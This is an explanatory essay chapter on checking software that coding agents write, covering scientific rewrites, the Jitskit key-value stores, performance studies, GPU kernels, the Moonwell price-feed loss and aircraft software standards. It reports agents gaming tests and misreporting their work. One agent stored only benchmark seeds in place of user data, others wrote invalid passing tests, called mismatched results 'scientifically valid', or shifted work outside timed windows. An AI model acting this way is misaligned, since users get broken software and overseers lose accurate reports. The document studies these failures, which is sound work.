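Most of these projects rewrote, updated or sped up an existing program, so the old version could serve as an oracle, as it did for Ladybird and Bun. The results were often excellent. For example, RustQC did in 15 minutes what took the older tools more than 15 hours, with equivalent numerical output. Reproducing a program's output is much easier than getting the science right, because there is an expected answer to check against, even if nobody knows whether that answer is true.

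Even with a reference program to compare against, a lot of work remains. The agents building rustar-aligner got stuck at about 90% agreement with STAR because several faults overlapped and every fix made some test worse. They made progress once they could add debugging output to STAR and trace individual RNA fragments through both programs until the results diverged.

The new program eventually agreed with STAR on more than 99.8% of 10,000 fragments from yeast. The team then ran it inside a complete analysis workflow, which revealed errors that the comparison had missed. One doubled the reported average quality of the data, and another worsened the estimates of each gene's activity.

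### When the reference runs out

The statistics package bayesm shows what can happen when an agent goes beyond the program it is copying. Economists use bayesm to estimate, for example, how much camera buyers care about price. It draws thousands of plausible values at random and averages them to get the estimate. Two correct runs won't match exactly, so Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho accepted the rewritten version if its averages were within a quarter of a standard deviation of the original's. The basic rewrite passed and took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

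They then had the agent add a sampling method that the original package didn't have. The method should take large steps for unknown quantities whose plausible values are widely spread, and small steps for those with a narrow spread. The agent's code did the opposite. The averages still agreed in the first tests, because all the spreads were similar and another part of the program compensated. The error became apparent on a model where one spread was about nine times wider than the others, and the method barely moved across it.

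A second fault biased a quantity that the averages didn't cover. Bai and Ho found it with *simulation-based calibration*, which creates artificial problems with known answers. The tester picks a true value at random from the range the model assumes and generates data from it. The tester then runs the program on the data and notes where the true value ranks among the values the program draws. With nine draws there are ten possible ranks, and over many repetitions a correct program should produce each equally often. The faulty program produced ranks towards one end too often. After the repairs, Bai and Ho repeated the procedure 500 to 1,000 times for each model and found no sign of bias.

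The agent's other extension copied a more flexible model from a related package. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average differed from the original's by more than the agreed limit. Correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can be high even if one set is always too large.

### When the check is wrong

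Scientists also had to check that the tests were correct. During work on HelixForge, an audit wrongly reported a problem with the DNA data because of how it sampled them, and the agents changed the program in response. An agent that keeps changing code until the tests pass can damage correct code if the tests are wrong.

The reverse happened with svb, a data compression library that James Ferguson, one of the rustar-aligner contributors, built with an agent. The agent kept substituting simpler methods that gave wrong results, and wrote tests that passed but weren't valid. Ferguson caught this only by reading the code at each step. For kuva, a scientific charting library, he checked more than 900 charts by eye because the agent would approve charts with overlapping labels or a flipped element.

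Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, found that the agent usually detected when its numbers differed from those of the older tools, but would call the differences "scientifically valid" and declare the task finished. He relied on an automatic comparison that flagged every changed value, and didn't review the code line by line.

The people who ran these projects wrote the accounts of them, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce every result. OpenAI employees carried out or helped with three of the eight. The projects are also a selected group, so we can't tell from them how often such work fails. I give more weight to the reported failures than to the successes, since the contributors had little reason to invent failures.

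Scientific software was often unreliable before agents began writing it. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published scripts in the statistics language R, in which 74% failed the first time the researchers ran them in a clean environment. They also list earlier software and data errors that undermined published research, including mistakes that invalidated findings about microbes in cancers. A script that crashes mostly wastes time, but a script that runs and gives a plausible wrong number can put that number in a paper, and other scientists may build on it before anyone notices.

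## Databases and GPU code, and the properties tests leave out

Scientists often have no known answer to test a simulation against, but a database has an obvious one, because it should return whatever someone last saved. Even so, tests can miss a serious fault. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an example that the computer scientist Ion Stoica gave at a conference in autumn 2026. A coding agent had made a simple database roughly six times faster, and the database still returned the right answers and passed its tests, but it no longer stored the data.

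### How the database became faster

The original account is *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). Their group at UC Berkeley, which includes Stoica, built Jitskit, a workflow in which agents design, write, test and criticise a *key-value store*, about the simplest kind of database. A key-value store saves a value under a key, such as an address under a customer number, and returns the value on request.

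The agents received a specification that listed the store's operations. Each read had to return the last value written, and the store had to work safely when many users accessed it at once. Within those limits, the agents had to maximise the number of operations per second. In the paper's example, the store holds 250 million values of 100 bytes each but may use only 8 gigabytes of memory. The values alone take up 25 gigabytes, so most of them have to stay on disk, which is much slower than memory.

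The test data came from YCSB, a standard speed benchmark for such databases, which calculates each value from the key and a small starting number called a seed. After about 12 rounds without progress, the agent exploited this by storing only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculating the value on every read. In the example above, the seeds would take about 4 gigabytes, so everything would fit in memory.

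The tests compared the bytes read back with the bytes written, and they matched. If a real customer had saved "14 Mill Lane", the database would have returned whatever the YCSB formula produced. *Durability* means that saved data survive a crash or power cut. This failure is worse than a loss of durability because the data were gone before any crash. A crash test with the same predictable values might also have passed, since the program could have recalculated them after a restart.

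A human reviewer found the trick because the sudden gain looked suspicious. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces the trick to two omissions. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and the benchmark didn't include the unpredictable values found in real use. The requirement to keep users' values seemed too obvious to mention, like the wholesaler's rule about who may see an invoice.

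Jitskit also has an auditing agent that looks for such shortcuts and writes tests to block them. The finished stores beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times. But Liu and colleagues found serious faults in these stores that the tests had missed. None of the stores reclaimed space from old data, because nothing filled up during a 30-second speed test. Several would eventually have hit a fixed limit and shut down, and one silently overwrote old keys. Another discarded new data in a situation that, according to a comment in its code, "should be extremely rare".

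### Crashes, heavy use and rare timings

Ordinary tests run briefly on small amounts of data, and they often perform one operation at a time on a machine that doesn't fail. So they can miss faults that appear only after a crash, under heavy use, or when two operations overlap.

Durability is easy to lose without noticing. When a program saves an order, the operating system may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. A test that immediately reads the order back will pass whether or not it has reached the disk, and the order is lost only if the power fails before the write. An agent can make every save faster by not waiting for the disk.

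Errors in *concurrency*, which means several operations running at the same time, are harder still to find. Suppose a bank account contains €100. The customer withdraws €50 from a cash machine while a partner transfers €30 out through the bank's app. The cash machine's withdrawal is a single step that nothing can interrupt. The app's takes two steps, because the app first reads the balance and then writes back the balance minus €30. There are three possible orderings:

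| Order of events | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Machine takes €50, app reads €50, app writes €20 | €20 (right) |
| App reads €100, app writes €70, machine takes €50 | €20 (right) |
| App reads €100, machine takes €50, app writes €70 | €70 (wrong) |

In the last row, the app overwrites the machine's withdrawal, and the bank loses €50. A test that makes one withdrawal after the other will never find this error, however many amounts it tries. Even withdrawals made close together rarely trigger it. If the app's two steps are a millisecond apart and the machine's withdrawal comes at a random moment within the same minute, the chance of the error is one in 60,000. Over a million such pairs, about 17 balances would still be wrong.

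The usual fix is a *lock*, which makes the machine wait until the app has finished. Locks slow the program down, and Krentsel and colleagues warn that an agent may remove them to increase speed. If no test triggers the bad ordering, the change looks like a pure improvement.

Jitskit's agents produced a similar fault while working on data from Meta. If a program reads a record while another is changing it, it can get a *torn read*, which is part old value and part new. To prevent this, the store checked a marker on each record before and after reading it, and tried again if the marker had changed. An agent then sped up updates that kept a value the same size, but its shortcut left the marker unchanged, so the store sometimes accepted a torn read. This happened three times in 675 million reads. Ten audits of the code missed the fault, and only a very large automatic test caught it. A test of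 a million reads would have had about a 0.4% chance of catching it.

### Fault injection and deterministic simulation

Engineers can look for such faults by causing the rare conditions on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. A test might cut the power after a save, fill the disk or drop a network message. It then restarts the program and checks that everything the program had reported as saved is still there.

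Some teams that build databases with agents already test speed and durability separately. DoltHub (2026) lists the tests for DoltLite, its database based on SQLite, which include about 5.7 million SQL query tests, 23 speed benchmarks and crash tests for durability. The separate categories are necessary because more query tests would not show whether data survives a crash.

Fault injection can't easily control timing. In an ordinary test, the operating system controls when each program runs, so a failure may not recur when someone tries to investigate it. *Deterministic simulation* solves this by running the whole system with a simulated clock, network and disk. The simulator sets the order of events from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same run.

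For the bank account, the simulator could pause the app after it reads the balance, let the cash machine finish and then resume the app. After each run, it would check that the balance plus the withdrawals equals €100. If seed 4,817 leads to the wrong balance, the agent can replay that seed to test each repair until one works. Replaying seeds suits coding agents well because it turns a fault that occurs once in 60,000 attempts into a test that fails reliably until the fault is fixed.

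In Software Engineering Daily's *Software Verification in the Age of Coding Agents* (2026), Carl Sverre of the testing company Antithesis discusses using this method on AI-generated code. A simulator can find unexpected orderings, but someone still has to supply the rule about the balance.

Like StrongDM's imitation services, a simulator can differ from the system it imitates. Some storage devices report that data is safely stored before it is, so a program can pass every simulated crash and still lose data in a real one. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend running a new version on a copy of real traffic, without affecting anyone, before releasing it gradually.

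### A rewrite of SQLite that was far too slow

Software can also be correct and durable but too slow to use. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (March 2026) describes how a programmer known online as KatanaLarp compared SQLite with a Rust version written by a language model. The Rust version compiled, passed its tests, and could read and write SQLite's files. But it took 20,171 times as long as SQLite to look up a row by its *primary key*, the identifier unique to each row.

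That number applies to one operation in one person's benchmark, so it doesn't mean the whole database was 20,000 times slower. It's also imprecise, because SQLite finds a row so quickly that a tiny timing error could shift the ratio by thousands. "Thousands of times slower" is a fairer summary, and that is still a serious problem because programs constantly look up rows by primary key.

Ordinary code can produce a gap this large. In a table of a million rows, a database with a sorted index can find a key in about 20 comparisons. A program that reads the rows one by one needs 500,000 on average, or 25,000 times as many. Both return the same row. On a test table with 100 rows, the slow method needs only about 50 comparisons, too few for anyone to notice a delay. Whatever caused the gap in this rewrite, a conformance suite like those used for the C compiler would not have revealed it.

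### What researchers found when they timed agents' work

Timing a lookup easily shows whether it is slow, but many projects accept agents' performance improvements without timing them. *Merged, Not Measured*, published in September 2026, examined 1,262 performance fixes that six agents had submitted to 582 repositories. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark.

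In one case, the agent Devin sped up the code that finds free appointments in the scheduling program Cal.com, and reported that the time had fallen from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers merged the change after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. Devin had also added a speed test, and a maintainer suggested lowering its limit from two seconds to one. A one-second limit would catch a return to the old speed, but the code could become several times slower and still pass.

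The researchers then timed 30 merged fixes themselves. Eighteen met their standard for delivering the promised improvement, three delivered less than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover. All 30 had changed a test, so they weren't a random sample, and fixes without test changes could be better or worse.

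The maintainers' rejections were not obviously mistaken, since only six of 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could run delivered their claimed improvement. This evidence is weaker than the result for merged fixes because it comes from a small pilot with three runs per fix, mostly on workloads that agents had built.

Agents may also speed up the wrong part of a program. Many large websites consist of *microservices*, small programs that each do one job and call each other over a network. If a page is slow because the shopping basket sends 50 separate requests to the price service, making the basket's own calculations twice as fast will hardly help. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, tested whether agents could find such causes by introducing known design mistakes into seven open-source applications, creating 65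 slower versions.

The score was the share of the lost speed that the agent recovered. For example, if a request took 100 milliseconds originally, 200 after the researchers slowed it down and 158 after the agent's repair, the score would be 42%. A repair scored zero if it failed any functional test, or if it gained speed by switching off security checks or logging or by weakening the protection of database transactions.

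Across 1,755 runs in the October 2026 study, the best combination of model and agent software averaged 42.0%. The most common failure was a valid change that didn't make the whole application measurably faster. The study used GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the strongest models might do better. The agents could run the speed test while they worked, but their instructions didn't explicitly tell them to measure anything, which a company could easily change.

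GPU code poses a different problem, because its purpose is speed and existing libraries can already produce the right answer. A *kernel* here is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two tables of numbers. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 30 operations that Alibaba runs in production, with 440 combinations of input sizes. They weighted each operation by its share of processor time, because five accounted for about 64% of the total.

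They compared each kernel with the fastest time the hardware could theoretically allow. Suppose an operation needs 400 billion calculations and must move 8 gigabytes of data. A processor that performs 100 trillion calculations a second needs at least 4 milliseconds for the calculations. If it can move 4 terabytes a second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds to move the data. The limit is the larger number, 4 milliseconds, so a kernel that takes 40 milliseconds scores 10%.

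The best of six agents scored 10.7%, and none matched the kernels already in production. Results on correctness tests looked much better. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of them, but only 43.8% of its solutions used the required programming language. Many of the others called PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library that could already do the calculation, so they produced the right numbers but not the new kernel the task asked for.

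The low scores, published in July 2026, are partly due to how the agents worked. Yang and colleagues also built an agent that repeatedly measured its kernels and could consult a library of optimisation advice. Its kernels outperformed Alibaba's hand-tuned versions of both *attention* operations, which are central to language models and take up a large share of processor time.

### Is speed easy to measure?

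Speed, however, is among the easiest properties to check. A clock gives an exact number within seconds and needs no expert judgment, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the fastest. Good evidence supports this. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers had Claude speed up the company's own website and desktop app. Before the work, three quarters of page loads let a user type within 3.1 seconds; afterwards, three quarters did so within 0.55 seconds. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) reports that agents made code 2 to 20 times faster, depending on the task.

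Both projects depended on decisions people made first. Anthropic's engineers chose four tasks that made up 95% of user activity and set up safeguards for the 3,000 changes that followed. Woolf attributes the gains to agents with "appropriate guardrails and constraints". Speed is easy to measure once someone has chosen what to time and specified everything the agent must not sacrifice to improve it.

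The choice of workload matters because an agent can tailor a program to it. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month improving a text-search engine against a public benchmark. The engine became heavily specialised to that benchmark, and it did reasonably well on other searches only after the agent learned that there would also be a hidden benchmark.

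Even a correct database can have this problem. In November 2026, Cornell researchers reported that agents had built formally verified database engines that ran known queries 22 to 61 times faster than two leading systems, DuckDB and Umbra. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) relays an analysis by Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, which attributes most of the gain to preparing for each query in advance, for instance by sorting suppliers by account balance while loading the data. Because the benchmark numbers its rows in a regular way, the engines could also calculate where a matching row was instead of searching for it. On other data, they would still give correct answers but lose that advantage.

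Neumann could tell from simple arithmetic that something was unusual. The benchmark's queries read about 15 gigabytes of data, which took at least 280 milliseconds to move through the test machine's memory. Umbra finished in about 540 milliseconds. An engine that read the same data could therefore be at most about twice as fast, so one that was 22 times faster was barely reading the data. Preparing for known queries is a good technique if a company runs the same ones every day, but it doesn't show how fast the engine would be on a new query. The researchers' general-purpose engine, which could answer any query of the supported kinds, was 1.27 to 3.4 times faster.

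Measuring speed also takes care. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that re-timed programs four benchmarks had labelled as fast. After 30 runs of each, only 6.11% were significantly faster than the standard versions. In HPCAgent-Bench itself, a separate program times each solution on hidden inputs and counts a speed-up only if it is statistically significant. Agents' results can also vary widely between attempts. One model's solutions to the same text-matching task ranged from half the original speed to 100 times faster.

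Agents can also exploit where timing starts and stops. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Code without the Jitskit workflow postponed part of the database's work until the untimed check after the speed test. In another, it truncated long values to a fixed length. Measuring speed more precisely would not have exposed either trick.

Improving an existing program is safer than building a new one, because the new version can be checked against the old one, as it was for Ladybird. Agents can also work under a stricter check. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program whose agents had to keep a formal proof valid after every optimisation. Without such a proof, nobody knows whether the faster database can still store a 4-megabyte value unless a test stores one, as Krentsel and colleagues point out.

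## A lending contract that mispriced its collateral

Unlike a database, which only has to return what its users saved, a program that lends money against valuables also needs a current price for them from outside the program. On 15 February 2026, Moonwell, a lending service that runs on blockchains, started using a price of $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200. Within minutes, other people's trading programs were taking its borrowers' tokens for about a dollar each. The commits for the change listed Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the C compiler, as a co-author.

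### How the contract lends money

A *blockchain* is a record of transactions copied across many computers, so no single owner can quietly change it. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Once a payment has gone through, it normally can't be reversed.

Moonwell's contracts let a customer deposit tokens as *collateral* and borrow other tokens against them. If the value of the collateral falls too close to the size of the loan, the contract lets anyone repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount. This is called *liquidation*. Bots do it automatically, according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026). Liquidation normally protects the people whose money Moonwell lends out, because someone repays the debt while the collateral still covers it.

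To decide whether a loan still has enough collateral, the contract reads prices from a *price feed*, which a company such as Chainlink publishes on the blockchain. Blockchain developers call the feed an oracle, but it isn't one in the testing sense because it only supplies an input to the program.

### The missing multiplication

The token was cbETH, which represents ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that earns rewards over time. Because of those rewards, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get the price of cbETH in dollars, the contract should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. The new configuration used only the 1.12, according to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

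| | Intended | As released |
|---|---|---|
| One cbETH in ether | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| One ether in dollars | About $1,964 | Left out |
| One cbETH in dollars | About $2,200 | $1.12 |
| A deposit of 10 cbETH | About $22,000 | $11.20 |

Suppose a borrower had deposited those 10 cbETH and borrowed $10,000. Before the change, the collateral was worth more than twice the loan. Afterwards, the contract valued it at $11.20, so a bot could repay about $10 of the debt and take all 10 tokens. The borrower then had no collateral but still owed about $9,990, and had little reason to pay it. Lenders call such a loan *bad debt*.

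Bots took 1,096.317 cbETH in this way. It was worth about $1,228 at the contract's price and $2.41 million at $2,200 per token.

A smaller group of users exploited the same price by borrowing cbETH. With a borrowing limit of 80%, someone who deposited $100 could take out 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000. They would have no financial reason to repay the loan, since repaying it would only return their $100 deposit. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, lists $1,033,393 of the service's $1,779,045 in bad debt as unpaid cbETH loans, so this second group may have caused more than half of it.

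MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) reports that Moonwell calculated each borrower's loss as the value of the collateral taken minus the debt the bots repaid. By that method, the borrower in the example lost $21,990. But a borrower who keeps the $10,000 loan has lost only about $12,000, and Moonwell has lost the other $9,990. Adding the borrowers' $2.68 million to the $1.78 million would therefore count some of the money twice.

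### Four minutes to notice, five days to correct

The change took effect at 6:01 pm UTC. According to Rekt, the first liquidations came in the same block (batch of transactions), so no person could have reacted in time to stop them. The change applied to every cbETH loan in that market at once, whereas a web shop could have tried a new price on 1% of its customers and rolled it back.

Anthias Labs, the company that managed Moonwell's risk, spotted the wrong price within four minutes. It cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing, which stopped people from taking out new loans at the false price. Moonwell's rules had long allowed a risk manager to change such limits without a vote, according to its proposal to expand to another network. Correcting the price itself required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days and, according to the post-mortem, could not be bypassed.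 Liquidations of existing loans continued in the meantime.

Judging by an older description from Moonwell, the five days probably consisted of three days of voting, a 24-hour delay, and another 24 hours on the second blockchain. A delay like this gives customers time to inspect a proposed change and withdraw their money if it is harmful. But it is a serious handicap when a harmful change is already live, because the repair has to wait too.

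Moonwell may have had a faster option. In 2024, its members voted on a security council that, according to the proposal, could pause borrowing and liquidation immediately in an emergency. Protos and Rekt report that liquidations continued, and neither mentions a pause. If the council still had that power in February, pausing liquidations would have protected whatever collateral the bots had not yet taken.

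Moonwell's risk manager reacted quickly but couldn't correct the price. An earlier incident shows that the power to pause a system isn't enough either if its operators react slowly. *CuEVM* (2026) describes how a faulty upgrade in August 2024 let people withdraw money they didn't own from the Ronin bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains. Someone exploited the fault about 12 seconds after the upgrade but took only $34. A withdrawal of $10 million followed about 49 minutes later, and the operators paused the bridge 38 minutes after that.

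A pause or a corrected price would not have returned tokens that bots had already taken. The bots had followed the contract's rules, and Moonwell could only offer compensation. Its plan would pay the 181 borrowers about $310,000 at first, or 12 cents for each dollar lost, and the remaining $2.37 million gradually from future revenue.

### What the change had passed

A contributor submitted the change as pull request 578. It had the routine purpose of connecting Moonwell's markets to new Chainlink contracts that would let the service capture some of the profit traders make when prices update.

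According to Rekt, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. The change then passed human review and went to a vote of Moonwell's members, where 99.1% of votes were in favour. The vote adds little evidence that the configuration was right, since most voters were presumably deciding whether they wanted the upgrade and relying on the reviewers to check the details.

The pull request also had tests. One of them, from the commits credited to Claude, checked that the price was greater than zero. This was a reasonable check, because the feed's number format allows negative values and a negative price would make no sense. But $1.12 is greater than zero, so the test passed.

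If the proposal went through the usual steps, its contents were public for days before it took effect. Anyone could have applied it to a copy of the blockchain and seen the new price of cbETH. Apparently nobody ran this check and reported the error.

### How much of the error was Claude's?

Some accounts attribute the error directly to the model. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, traces the loss to faulty code that Claude co-authored. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view. Rekt also concludes that the AI made the error.

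Rekt's own details don't establish that. A co-author line shows that a model took part in a commit, but not which code it wrote. Rekt credits Claude with correcting how the code validates numbers, adding a way to avoid installing the same feed twice, removing an unused import, and adding the test for a price above zero. None of these contributions involved choosing the feed for cbETH. The published evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that Claude worked on the change and didn't flag the fault. Copilot and the human reviewers didn't flag it either.

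Krum Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to the co-author line, first blamed Claude. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, Pashov later softened the criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project's testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy similarly argued that an automated test of the whole system catches such errors whoever wrote the code, but that in this case "there was no test case for price sanity".

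Ohtamaa also gave Claude the pull request and asked which price-feed address was incorrect and why. A correct answer would be only weak evidence that Claude could catch the error in an ordinary review, because Claude would know from the question that one of the addresses was wrong. Such hints help a great deal, as Anthropic found in its experiments with logic bugs.

AI could still have contributed indirectly. Patrick Collins of the security company Cyfrin warned that AI is very good at convincing people that their code is good, and tidy edits such as Claude's could make a reviewer less suspicious of the rest. Protos reports that other critics pointed to the contributor's GitHub profile, which showed more than 1,000 commits in the previous week. That is about one every ten minutes, day and night, which is too fast for anyone to read code carefully, but it doesn't show how much attention this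 change received.

Moonwell's earlier losses are better evidence that the weakness wasn't specific to AI. In November 2025, a Chainlink feed reported that one wrsETH, a token meant to track the price of ether, was worth about 1.65 million ether. An attacker exploited this within 30 seconds, leaving Moonwell with $3.7 million in bad debt, about twice as much as in February. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, noted that Moonwell had no safeguard to identify unrealistic prices. Three months later, Moonwell still had no safeguard that stopped a price of $1.12.

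### Comparing the price with the market

The check that would have caught the February error is short. In simplified form, with the market price taken from somewhere other than the feed, it might look like this:

```
market = exchange_price("cbETH")
difference = abs(contract_price - market)
assert difference < 0.10 * market
```

With a market price of $2,200, the check would have allowed an error of at most $220. The contract's price was off by $2,198.88, so the check would have failed, which could have stopped the change.

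More tests of the code alone would not have caught the error. Programmers often test a contract with an imitation feed. If the imitation reports 2,200 and the contract then uses a price of $2,200, the test passes, even if the real feed gives the price in ether instead of dollars. The specification required the contract to use the market price of cbETH, and whether it does depends on what the feed's number means and what the token sells for that day, which are facts outside the code. A formal proof that the contract handles every price correctly would also have missed the error, unless it covered where the price came from.

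Running the change on a copy of the live blockchain would have produced the actual $1.12. Moonwell had already published a tool for rehearsing proposals this way on its older networks. But someone would still have had to compare the result with an expected price to catch the error.

Checking this change didn't even require the market price. The upgrade was supposed to change how Moonwell received prices while leaving the prices about the same, so the old configuration could have served as the reference, as the old JavaScript engine did for Ladybird. A fall from $2,200 to $1.12 at the switch would have been obvious.

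That comparison would not have helped in November, when the feed went wrong without any change to Moonwell's code. A test before release can't catch a feed that goes wrong later. The contract also needs to check the price while it runs, and it needs a rule for what to do when the check fails, such as refusing new loans and liquidations until someone has looked at the price.

Choosing the tolerance is harder than writing the check. In March 2026, another lending service, Aave, priced a token just 2.85% too low, which triggered about $26 million in liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). A 10% tolerance would have let that error through, even though it was large enough to affect people who had borrowed close to their limit. Suppose a borrower owes $94 on collateral worth $100, and liquidation starts when the debt exceeds 95% of the collateral's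 value. If the contract values the collateral at $97.15, the debt appears to be 96.8% of it, and the borrower loses tokens on a sound loan.

A tolerance of 1% would catch an error of that size, but it could also block legitimate liquidations in a crash, when prices move quickly and sources disagree. During the market crash of 10 October 2025, Chainlink's prices differed from those on exchanges on the same blockchain, and Moonwell had $12 million in liquidations and $1.7 million in bad debt. Someone who understands the market has to decide how much disagreement is normal, and that may change from week to week.

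## Flight software and the limits of testing for rare failures

Moonwell's contract used a wrong price every time, so comparing it with the market price once would have exposed the error. The faults that most worry aircraft engineers may appear only once in millions of flying hours, for example when a sensor fails during an unusual gust. Near the ground, a wrong command to the control surfaces can kill everyone on board.

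### How aircraft software gets approved

Regulators in the US and Europe accept a document called DO-178C as the usual way to show that software is fit to fly. According to *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), two industry bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, developed it around traceability, verification and an assessment of risk. It lists objectives that a development team must meet, and the list grows with the harm that a failure could do:

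| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
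| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount of code |

A program that moves the elevators would be Level A, while one that shows films to passengers may be Level E.

Engineers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and the links must be traceable in both directions. A requirement without a test is a gap, and engineers must justify or remove any code without a requirement. An agent that adds a helpful feature nobody asked for would therefore create a problem. Engineers must also base the tests on the requirements, and only afterwards measure which code the tests exercised, to find out what the tests missed.

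The strictest kind of coverage is called *modified condition/decision coverage*. Suppose an aircraft has spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing. They should open if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
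| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, and the result changes, so the arming affects the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the weight, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the wheels. If a programmer had left out the check on the wheels, test 4 would fail.

These tests can't show that the requirement is sensible. On a flooded runway, the wheels may slide without spinning, and an aircraft that is still partly flying puts little weight on its gear. The spoilers would then stay closed just when the pilot needs them. The code passes verification, because it meets the requirement and passes all four tests, but it fails validation.

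For the most critical objectives, DO-178C requires independence, meaning that the checking must be done by someone other than the author or by a tool that performs an equivalent check. Before engineers can rely on a tool's output without verifying it, they must *qualify* the tool, which means collecting evidence that it can be trusted for that purpose. Qualifying a language model is difficult because it may give different answers to the same request.

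Other industries have similar standards. ISO 26262 grades the functions of a car from A to D, and IEC 62304 puts medical-device software into classes A to C. Both require more evidence as the possible harm increases.

### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Each critical system on an airliner is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of its many critical systems. The requirement formally excludes software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable when engineers quantify every other risk.

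Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and that it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of a clean run is then e^(−λt). If λ were so high that this probability came to less than 5%, the clean run would have been a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which the probability is exactly 5%:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / t ≈ 3 / t

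A thousand clean hours therefore show only that the program probably fails less often than once every 333 hours. Lowering that bound to one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion clean hours, or roughly 340,000 years. The figure of one in 67,000 for the random programs that Regehr ran through the C compiler comes from the same rule.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait for a first failure under a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The average wait would be over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

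Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. If someone with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for *t* hours without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without a failure. Anyone much more confident than that must have other grounds, such as knowledge of how the program was built.

The 3/*t* rule also depends on assumptions that real testing may not meet:

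- The failure rate is constant. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing rate would take even more testing to measure.
- The test conditions resemble real flights. A thousand hours of smooth cruising reveal little about landing in a crosswind.
- The oracle notices every failure.
- Nobody changes the program. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so, strictly speaking, the count starts again at zero.

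The last assumption fits coding agents particularly badly, because they change the code whenever a test fails. Fixing faults improves a program with diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that, for each one, the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

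Computers have become much faster since 1993. If 10,000 machines each simulated flights at 100 times real speed, they would complete three billion hours in about four months, which a large manufacturer could afford. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but argues that the main doubt then moves to whether the simulation and the oracle, which judges whether the software behaved correctly, can be trusted. For example, a simulator that never lets ice block two airspeed sensors at once can run for a billion hours without testing how the software responds when that happens. An AI agent could write thousands of extra scenarios, but it may leave out the same ones as the people who built the simulator. Formal proof, which the next section describes, doesn't rely on sampling but has its own assumptions.

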